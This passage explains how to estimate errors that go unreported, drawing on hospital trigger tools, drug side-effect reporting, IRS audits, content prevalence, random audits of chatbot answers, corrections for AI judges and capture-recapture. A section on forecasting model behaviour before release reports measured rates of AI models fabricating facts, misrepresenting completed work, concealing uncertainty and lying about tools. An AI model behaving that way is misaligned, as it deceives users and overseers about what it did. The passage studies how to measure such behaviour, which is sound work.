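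1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours and left more than 30 days earlier. The delay lets reviewers see whether the patient had to come back, which is itself a trigger.
2. Two reviewers, often nurses, go through each record separately for at most 20 minutes. They skip from one likely place to the next, starting with the discharge codes and the discharge summary, then the medicines and laboratory results.
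3. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the notes around it. A blood test might show that a patient's blood was clotting far too slowly. If the patient was taking a blood thinner and bled, the reviewers record an adverse event. If there was no bleeding or other harm, they move on.
4. They grade each event, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death.
5. The reviewers compare their lists and agree on one. A physician then goes over the agreed summary and has the final say.

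Most triggers are false alarms, and reviewers also record any harm they find without one. The twenty-minute limit dates from the first trials, when reviewers tended to prefer thinner records, which would have biased the sample. Reviewers can't find everything in a thick record in that time. Griffin and Resar accept this because they designed the tool to track a rate over time, not to find every event. With only twenty records a month, the rate fluctuates, so a hospital has to combine many samples before it can see a trend.

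The method works because harm tends to leave traces, such as an abnormal test result or an unplanned transfusion, even when nobody reports it. Chatbot logs contain some similar clues, such as a user asking the same question twice, but a user who believes a wrong answer leaves none.

### What hospital staff reported

The largest factor in the table comes from *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011). The study applied three methods to the records of 795 randomly chosen patients in hospitals that had invested heavily in patient safety. The trigger tool found 354 adverse events, an automatic search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4. The "ten times" in the title compares the trigger tool with the discharge codes, but the tool found almost 90 times as many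 events as staff had reported.

Of the 393 events, 22 contributed to a death or required treatment to keep the patient alive, and staff had reported none of them.

At one hospital, a separate team examined all the records on the same patients, including those of their earlier and later care. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event, the discharge codes 5.8%, and voluntary reports none. The 94.9% is probably too high, since both the tool and the review relied on written records and would miss harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that observers who watch care directly find more events than reviewers of records do.

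The three counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event, or the paper credited each event to only one method. If the methods never overlapped, the trigger tool missed 39 events, including four of the eight that contributed to deaths. All the authors had some affiliation with IHI, which created the tool and partly funded the study. *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek, Parry and Goldmann, 2011) provides some evidence that the tool gives consistent results, reporting satisfactory agreement between hospitals' own reviewers and external ones.

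The study counted any physical injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so a factor of 98 doesn't mean that staff overlooked 98 mistakes for every one they reported. By that definition a third of the patients suffered harm, compared with fewer than 4% in older American studies that used narrower definitions. Incident forms, however, are mostly about mistakes. Griffin and Resar cite research in which staff reported only 10% to 20% of errors, and 90% to 95% of the reported errors had harmed nobody. A hospital can therefore collect many reports of harmless mistakes while many of its patients have injuries that nobody attributed to a mistake.

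A national study made a cleaner comparison by asking hospitals about individual events. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had already examined the care of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses screened the records with a version of the trigger tool, and physicians reviewed the suspicious cases and found 302 harmful events. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG investigators described each event to the hospital involved and asked whether its incident reporting system contained it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, including 2 of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death.

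Hospital administrators thought that 62% of all the events went unreported because staff had probably not seen them as something to report, for example because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually report but had not reported this time. If the administrators were right, staff never considered filling in a form for most of the events, which suggests that simpler forms would have recovered only a minority of them.

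Staff recognised some kinds of harm much more easily than others. They had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at one time and place, while an infection develops over days and may look like part of the illness. Administrators worried that this uneven reporting drew money towards preventing falls and away from problems such as blood clots. A chatbot developer who hears more about broken code than about wrong medical advice has much the same problem.

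The 14% may be somewhat too low because HHS OIG did not question hospitals until about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost the reports or preferred not to hand them over.

Even conspicuous harm can go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's work, lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of resident falls that led to major injury and hospitalization. Home health agencies failed to report more than half of such falls among their patients. Somebody must have noticed nearly all of these falls, so the unreported ones were mostly noticed but never reported.

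### More captured events, but no more harm

The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Physicians had found 299 harm events among 770 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals responded about 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49% of these events and had clearly captured 94, or 35%. The other 16% were unclear. The correction factor is 2.8, or about 2 if the hospitals had captured all the unclear ones.

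Hospitals had missed 86% of events ten years earlier, so they appear to have become much better at detecting harm. They did not clearly get better at preventing it, since both samples contained about 39 harmful events per 100 patients. HHS OIG warns against comparing the two rates directly, because its methods and the Medicare population had changed.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the events recorded in hospitals' own systems rose from about 5 per 100 patients to about 14. Someone who saw only those records would conclude that hospitals had become more than twice as dangerous. Ten of the administrators in the 2012 study had said that such data could be hard to interpret, since more reports of an event can mean either that it happens more often or that staff report it more often. A chatbot company that adds a convenient "report an error" button should likewise expect more reports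 even if errors haven't increased.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in the question. The 2012 study asked about incident reporting systems, while the follow-up also covered "other surveillance systems". Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients had flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at searching for harm while their staff reported no more of it than before. The hospitals were still no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

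Most research in these fields measured the gap only once, but these two studies provide a correction factor for two dates, and it fell between them. The fall is only weak evidence against the argument that the gap widens as AI models improve, because harm had not become noticeably rarer. But it does show that a correction factor can change a great deal in ten years, so a company shouldn't apply one it measured for an old model to a new one.

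Regulators heard about even fewer events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) follows the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to outside bodies. Hospitals reported 5 of these and voluntarily reported 7 of the others. Not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations, outsiders learned of 12 of the 266 events.

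Some of the failures were errors of judgement. Staff at one hospital did not report an intestinal infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but physicians who reviewed the record found that it developed more than three days after admission. In another case, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery and died. The hospital could not confirm whether it had reported the case to the state.

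### Side effects of medicines

Once a medicine is on sale, regulators depend heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, so the number they found could be compared with the number reported to local, regional or national systems. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported.

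If reports miss 94% of cases, the true number is about 17 times the number reported. In the middle half of the studies, the missing share ranged from 82% to 98%, which gives factors from under 6 to 50. When nearly all cases are missing, a few percentage points change the factor a lot. A regulator who multiplied the number of reports by 17 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

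Doctors did not reliably report even serious side effects. In five studies of general practice, 80% of the more serious side effects went unreported, compared with 95% of all side effects. In five hospital studies, 95% of the serious ones went unreported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, mention that an earlier version of their review had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If so, a training course could considerably increase the number of reports without any change in the medicine. For example, if doctors went from reporting 6% of side effects to 9%, the number of reports would rise by half.

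Reports can still reveal that a problem exists. A few reports of the same rare reaction may be enough to start an investigation, even if most cases never reach the regulator. But reports are much less useful for estimating how often the reaction happens.

### Random tax audits

People who hide income don't report themselves, so a tax authority has to look for them. In its ordinary audits, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly picks returns that seem likely to be wrong. The results are a poor guide to the typical return, just as conversations that users have flagged are a poor guide to the typical chatbot answer. The IRS has therefore also audited random samples. According to *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, a sample in the older programme contained about 50,000 individual returns, and the precision of the estimates also depended on a substantial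 correction for what the auditors had missed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that that correction still raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, trained examiners with legal powers to demand documents found only about half of the missing tax.

To estimate the other half, the IRS has used **detection controlled estimation**, a method the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990. It relies on differences in how much examiners find.

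Suppose the IRS divides 300 similar returns at random among three examiners. Ana finds an average of $1,000 in unreported tax per return, Ben finds $700 and Carla $400. Because the returns were assigned at random, each examiner's returns should have about the same average unreported tax, so the differences must come mainly from the examiners. If Ana finds everything, then Ben finds 70% and Carla 40%, and the true average is $1,000 per return. The three examiners found $700 per return on average, so the correction factor is about 1.4.

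Real examiners do not get similar piles. One may handle farmers and another restaurant owners. Feinstein's method therefore estimates two relationships at once. One predicts how much a taxpayer hides from features of the return, such as the type of income. The other predicts what share of the hidden amount a given examiner will find. Put together:

amount found = amount hidden × share the examiner finds

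This has the same form as the equation for the noticed error rate, *e* × *d*, and the same difficulty, because the audit data contain only the product. Comparing examiners makes it possible to separate the two factors. Taxpayers file their returns before they know who will audit them, so the choice of examiner can affect how much the IRS finds but not how much the taxpayer hid. This approach needs only one examiner per return, unlike methods that compare two people's checks of the same work.

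Comparing examiners gives only their relative detection rates. Estimating the total hidden tax requires an assumption about the best examiners, such as that they find everything. The three examiners' results can't show whether Ana does. If she misses a fifth of the hidden tax, the true average is $1,250 per return instead of $1,000, and the correction factor is 1.8 instead of 1.4.

The method is therefore weakest where all examiners miss the same thing. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that the random audits of 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves. Even a careful examiner can miss a foreign account when working only from the usual documents. An audit of chatbot answers would have the same weakness if all the checkers relied on the same encyclopedia,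 or if several AI judges shared a false belief.

The correction can also go out of date. The IRS used some version of the method for every estimate from tax year 2001 through 2014–2016. For 2006 it had too few new audits for a full analysis, so it reworked the 2001 data and adjusted the result. The 2006 estimate therefore can't properly show whether examiners had become better or worse at finding hidden income since 2001.

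GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why the estimate of undetected underreporting is so large. Knowing the causes might help examiners find more of the underreporting. In July 2025, the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group, for a publication due in summer 2026. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* argues that such a review may be justified but should not delay the scheduled figures, which would serve as a baseline for judging recent changes in tax law and staffing. The same argument applies to any audit used to track a trend. If a better method replaces the old one without a period of overlap, nobody can tell whether the errors changed or only the way of counting them.

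Totals can also mislead, because the amount of unpaid tax can rise when people owe more, even if they comply at the same rate. The IRS (2024) projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, $200 billion a year more than for 2014–2016, yet described the rate of voluntary compliance as steady.

### Sampling what people see

Social media companies receive vast numbers of complaints about posts, but these are a poor measure of how much rule-breaking material people see. Users report posts they merely dislike, and members of a hateful group have little reason to report one another.

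Facebook and YouTube therefore estimate **prevalence**, the share of views that go to material that breaks their rules. They draw a random sample of views and have reviewers judge whether the content breaks the rules. Because they sample views, a post viewed a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one viewed once.

Facebook first published a figure for hate speech for the third quarter of 2020, when it reported 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000 views of content. YouTube reported that rule-breaking videos of all kinds received 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the fourth quarter of 2020, a rate more than 70% lower than three years before.

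Facebook also said in 2020 that it had found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Users were the first to report only about one in twenty of those posts, which implies a correction factor of about 20 before counting the hate speech the company missed. The 95% is a share of the hate speech Facebook caught, not of all the hate speech on the site. According to estimates in internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the total. Facebook answered that prevalence was the more important figure because it measures what people see. That is a reasonable defence of prevalence, but it doesn't make the 95% more informative.

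Measured prevalence depends on the reviewers, whose mistakes distort it more as violations become rarer. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views break the rules, and reviewers catch 8 of them but also wrongly flag 5 harmless ones, so they report 13. If the company then halves the real rate to 5, the reviewers will catch 4, still wrongly flag about 5, and report 9, a fall of less than a third. An audit of a very accurate chatbot could understate its improvement in the same way, unless someone checks for correct answers that the auditors wrongly marked as errors.

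Usually only one person reads each chatbot answer, so sampling answers amounts to sampling views. A search engine that shows the same stored AI answer to many people should count each view separately.

Platforms could also use these samples to test whether users catch a smaller share of violations as violations become rarer. Each quarter, the company could look up whether any user had reported each rule-breaking post in the sample. If the reported share fell along with prevalence, while the rules and the reporting button stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that users were catching a smaller share.

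## Estimating missed errors from a random audit

Tax authorities and hospitals find unreported problems by checking cases that nobody complained about. A chatbot company can do the same with its answers. The audit has to include answers that nobody flagged, because those contain all the errors users missed.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a week and users flag 1,100 of them. Experts check every flagged answer and find that 990 are wrong and 110 are correct. The company then draws 1,000 of the 98,900 unflagged answers at random, and auditors find errors in 30. That is 3% of the sample, so about 3% of all the unflagged answers should be wrong too.

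| | Answers | Errors | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,100 | 990 | Experts checked all of them |
| Unflagged | 98,900 | about 2,967 | 30 errors in a random 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 3,957 | Sum of the two |

The true error rate is about 4%, and users caught about a quarter of the errors. They may have noticed more than they flagged.

Another random sample might have contained 22 errors or 38, so the number of missed errors is better given as a range. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1,900 to 4,000. This range implies a true error rate between 2.9% and 5.0%, with users flagging between 20% and 34% of the errors.

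The experts did not need to check every flag to get this estimate. If they had checked a random 100 flags and spent the other 1,000 checks on unflagged answers, the margin of error would have shrunk from about 1,050 errors either way to about 740. The company may still want to check all the flags so it can fix the problems.

Suppose the company repeats the audit on its next model. Users flag 500 of the new model's 100,000 answers, experts confirm 450 of those as errors, and auditors find 20 errors in 1,000 unflagged answers. The estimated correction factor rises from 4.0 to 5.4. But the 95% intervals overlap so much (2.9 to 5.1 for the old model and 3.5 to 7.3 for the new one) that the difference could easily be due to chance. The company would have to check about 5,000 unflagged answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size.

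### When errors are rare

A random audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random answers are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, 300 random answers would all be correct about 5% of the time. A clean audit of 300 answers is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 errors a week in the example. More generally, when an audit of *n* answers finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

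The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If auditors catch only 80% of errors and find none in 300 answers, the upper limit is 1.25% instead of 1%.

The rule also gives an upper limit, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it for side effects discovered only after a medicine went on sale. Regulators advise them to base the stated frequency on the rule and not on the rate of spontaneous reports. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 trial patients had it, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100, even if the real frequency is 1 in 10,000.

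Estimating a low error rate takes many more checks than estimating a high one. The table shows how many randomly chosen answers auditors must check to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value.

| True error rate | Answers to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 550 | 90 hours |
| 4% | about 1,500 | 250 hours |
| 1% | about 6,100 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.1% | about 61,000 | 10,200 hours |

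In each row, the auditors find about 60 errors. The precision of the correction factor depends mainly on that number. If a company keeps its audit the same size, the auditors will find fewer errors with each better model, and the correction factor will be less precise.

### Checking risky answers more often

Auditors can find more errors in the same time by using **stratified sampling** to concentrate on answers that are likely to be wrong. The company sorts the answers into groups, checks a larger share of the answers in the riskier groups, and then weights each group's results by the total number of answers in it.

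Suppose 10,000 of the 98,900 unflagged answers are about medicine and law, where the company expects more errors. Its auditors check 300 of these and 700 of the others. They find 60 errors in the 300 and 8 in the 700.

| | Medicine and law | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged answers | 10,000 | 88,900 |
| Answers checked | 300 | 700 |
| Errors found | 60 | 8 |
| Answers that each checked answer represents | 33 | 127 |
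| Estimated errors | 2,000 | 1,016 |

The total is about 3,000 missed errors, with a margin of about 830 either way instead of 1,050. A simple random sample would need about 1,600 checks to be that precise. The weighting is essential because the auditors found errors in 6.8% of the answers they checked, and applying that percentage to all the unflagged answers would give more than 6,700 errors.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the company misjudges which answers are risky, as long as it checks enough randomly chosen answers from every group. But its ideas about risk probably come from errors people have noticed. If it checked only 50 of the "safe" answers, each would represent almost 1,800 others, and a kind of error nobody expected could easily be missing from the sample.

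Stratified sampling may also keep auditors more alert. Like anyone who searches for rare targets, they are subject to the prevalence effect, so they may pay closer attention when 7% of the answers they check are wrong than when 3% are.

### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

Auditors miss some errors and mark some correct answers as wrong. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening tests. For an audit, the correction uses **sensitivity**, the share of errors that auditors catch, and **specificity**, the share of correct answers that they accept.

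estimated rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula from the observation that the answers marked as wrong are a mixture of real errors and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. If auditors are as likely to reject a correct answer as a wrong one, the formula divides by zero and their verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

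In the first example, auditors marked 3% of the unflagged answers as wrong. If their sensitivity is 80% and their specificity 99%, the estimated error rate is 0.02 / 0.79, or 2.5%. About 25 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, of which the auditors caught 20 and missed 5. They also wrongly marked about 10 of the 975 correct answers. The estimate of missed errors for the week falls from 2,967 to about 2,500.

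Both figures can differ from one group of answers to another. In the example, the experts confirmed 90% of the flagged answers. With a sensitivity of 80%, they would have confirmed only 80% even if every flag had been right, so they must catch a larger share of errors when a user has already pointed to the problem. A company that measured its auditors' sensitivity on flagged answers would overestimate how well they do on unflagged answers.

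In *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), people reviewed vibration recordings of industrial equipment for signs of faults, and their specificity varied widely. In a blind test on the hardest recordings, their false-alarm rate was 57.9%. The researchers therefore corrected each group of recordings separately, assuming false-alarm rates of 5% to 10% for the easier groups and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard cases.

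### Why false flags dominate when errors are rare

When nearly all answers are correct, auditors who wrongly mark even a small share of them as errors can produce more false errors than there are real ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of positive test results that are true. The table applies it to auditors with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity who check 10,000 answers.

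| True error rate | Errors caught | False flags | Share of marked answers that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 2.5% | 200 | 98 | 67% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The estimate therefore depends heavily on specificity when errors are rare. If the auditors who observed 3% had a specificity of 98% instead of 99%, the estimate would fall from 2.5% to 1.3%. At 97% it would be zero, because false flags would account for all 30 errors they flagged. With specificity at 99%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 70% would raise the estimate only to 2.9%.

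A second expert can remove most of the false flags by rechecking the 30 answers that the first auditors marked as wrong. This takes much less work than rechecking all 1,000, but it doesn't catch the errors the first auditors missed.

Uncorrected false flags can also make the gap between noticed and true errors seem to widen when it has not. Suppose an old model errs in 4% of its answers and a new one in 1%, and users notice a quarter of each model's errors. The true correction factor is four for both. If the auditors catch every error but also reject 1% of correct answers, they will measure error rates of about 5% and 2%, and the apparent correction factor will rise from five to eight. Anyone who reports a widening gap should therefore measure how often the auditors flag correct answers, as well as how often they miss errors.

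Wrong reference answers cause the same problem in benchmarks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examines how mislabeled test data can make language models look worse than they are. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%, and a model can score higher only by repeating some of the mistakes. A model whose true error rate falls from 10% to 1% will appear to improve from about 12% to about 3%, so a tenfold reduction in errors will look like a fourfold one.

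### Using an AI judge on everything

An AI judge could read all 98,900 unflagged answers, but its raw verdicts can be badly wrong. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its verdicts overstate a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75%, and understate it if the true figure is higher. If a model is right 96% of the time, the judge would reject about 12% of its answers, three times the true error rate.

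*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine cheap machine verdicts with a small number of reliable ones. In an audit, the AI judge reads every answer and experts check a random sample. The company takes the error rate the judge found in the sample, subtracts the rate the experts found, and then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate for all the answers.

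Suppose the judge marks 5.0% of all unflagged answers as wrong. In the random sample of 1,000, it marks 5.3% as wrong, while the experts find errors in 3.0%. The judge overstated the error rate in the sample by 2.3 percentage points, so the estimate for all unflagged answers is 5.0% minus 2.3 points, or 2.7%. This is lower than the experts' 3.0% because, by chance, the sample had a slightly larger share of answers that the judge marks as wrong.

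The method does not assume that the judge is accurate, but the experts' sample must be random and, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the judge's verdicts must not depend on the experts' labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares even informal adjustments, such as rewording the judge's instructions after looking at disagreements in the sample, to manipulating data to get a significant result. The experts must also be right, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

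A poor judge can make the original method less precise than using the experts alone. If the judge in the example caught 21 of the 30 errors and wrongly marked 32 correct answers, the interval would be about 18% wider than the experts' own. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

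Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ here is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 2.9% and makes the 1,000 expert checks as informative as about 1,340 would be without the judge.

Arawjo rates a judge by the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. By this rule of thumb, a judge should score at least 0.4 and is not worth using below 0.2. The judge in the example scores about 0.26. A judge that caught 70% of errors and rejected 3% of correct answers would score 0.52 if 20% of the answers were wrong, but only 0.07 if 0.5% were wrong. A judge that was useful for auditing an old model can therefore become almost useless for a better one, even if it judges just as well.

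The company would gain more by running the judge first and using the answers it marks as the risky group for stratified sampling. If about a fifth of the expert checks went to those answers, 1,000 checks would be as informative as about 2,100 random ones.

### High agreement is not enough

Researchers often report that an AI judge largely agrees with people and then treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong, using 860 essays by American students learning English. The average score from six AI judges had what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement with human raters. But the AI scores differed significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated the essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

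A correction based on 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false difference. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays, it produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using the human ratings alone. Averaging six judges had not solved the problem, because the judges could share the same bias.

The Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct for an AI judge's errors, but researchers disagree about when to prefer it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. They kept 10% of the votes as the human-labelled sample and used AI judges for the rest. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals based on raw judge verdicts never contained the true win rate. The *PPI++* intervals contained it about 90%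 of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but at 76 to 96 points they were too wide to be useful.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works when the share of errors in the labelled sample differs from the share in the answers being audited. A company could reuse last year's expert labels if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues also found that, for each of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, using the human labels directly gave a more precise result than using them to correct the judge.

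Reusing old labels to compare models is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that had known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the AI judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
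|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| *PPI++*, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared labels, the correction made the error worse and made the better model appear far behind the other. *PPI++* identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Estimates of progress between models that rely on an AI judge can therefore be misleading unless experts label a new sample for each model, and even then they may be poor if the judge is weak. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels a study needs, and warns that treating a model's predictions as expert labels makes the planned sample too small.

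### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A new model's live answers can be audited only after release, but OpenAI has tried to forecast before release how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including fabricated facts and false claims about completed work. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

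OpenAI's older tests reuse prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on kinds of forbidden content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests did so in 7. In three of the six cases the older tests got wrong, they had found no violations by either model and so predicted no change. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a random sample of ordinary use is a better guide to a new model than a collection of known failures.

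The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were about ten times as big. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

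| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the worst of the 20 forecasts. The simulation predicted the sharp rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. OpenAI classes fabrication as misalignment, so the figure presumably leaves out most honest mistakes and is much lower than the true error rate.

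Overall, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That advantage is hard to use, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they revised the forecasts using an improved simulation.

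Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When GPT-5.4 replied again to its own users' conversations, the graders found different rates than in the original replies. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the likely main cause, a difference in how the simulation generated replies.

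Even a perfect simulation would have limits. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for rare failures. The replayed conversations also come from users of the previous model, and people may bring harder work to a better model.

The same graders produce the forecast and check it, which is the biggest limitation for estimating missed errors. If they miss half of the fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier work, but finding out how many fabrications they miss in these conversations would require experts to check a random sample of replies, including those the graders passed.

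Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the simulation on public data. Williams and colleagues had three models reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations and found an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Experts could then check a random sample of replies from an old and a new model to the same messages. This would compare the models' true error rates, but calculating a correction factor for each model would still require flags from users who had read that model's answers.

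## Estimating missed errors from overlapping checks and planted errors

To correct an audit for the errors its checkers missed, auditors need to know what share of errors the checkers catch. The random audit example assumed 80%. Nobody can count the errors that every checker missed, but auditors can estimate the number by comparing what two checkers found, or by planting errors and seeing how many the checkers catch.

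### Two proofreaders

Suppose two people proofread the same book separately. One finds 30 misprints and the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, so together they have found 36. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, explained how to estimate the number they both missed. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30 misprints, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the misprints, then her 24 are 60% of the total, so the book has about 40 misprints and both readers missed about 4.

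If the readers find *A* and *B* misprints, with *C* in common:

total ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

still missed ≈ (*A* − *C*) × (*B* − *C*) / *C*

The method is called **capture-recapture** because biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark, and release some fish, then check what share of the next catch is marked. The estimate is rough when the numbers are as small as the proofreaders'. The 95% interval for the total extends to about 45, so there could be anywhere from zero to nine misprints left.

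Polya calls the independence of the two readers "an essential assumption". *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) points out that no rigorous theorem supported his argument, and proves one, but a theorem can't ensure that real readers are independent. For them to be independent, the second reader must be as likely to find a misprint the first reader missed as one the first reader found. That is unlikely if some misprints are easier to see than others, even when the readers work separately.

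The lists must also contain only real errors. Biologists who identify animals by their DNA sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that these "ghost" animals add to the count but never appear in the overlap, so the estimate is too high. If the second proofreader also marked six correct words as misprints, her list would grow to 30 and the estimated total would rise from 40 to 50.

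### When some errors are harder to see

Now suppose a text contains 100 errors, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. Each reader has a 90% chance of finding each obvious error and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. The table shows the average results.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Each reader finds | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Both readers find | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |
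| At least one reader finds | 39.6 | 11.4 | 51 |
| Neither reader finds | 0.4 | 48.6 | 49 |
| Polya's estimate of the errors that neither finds | 0.4 | 48.6 | 2.5 |

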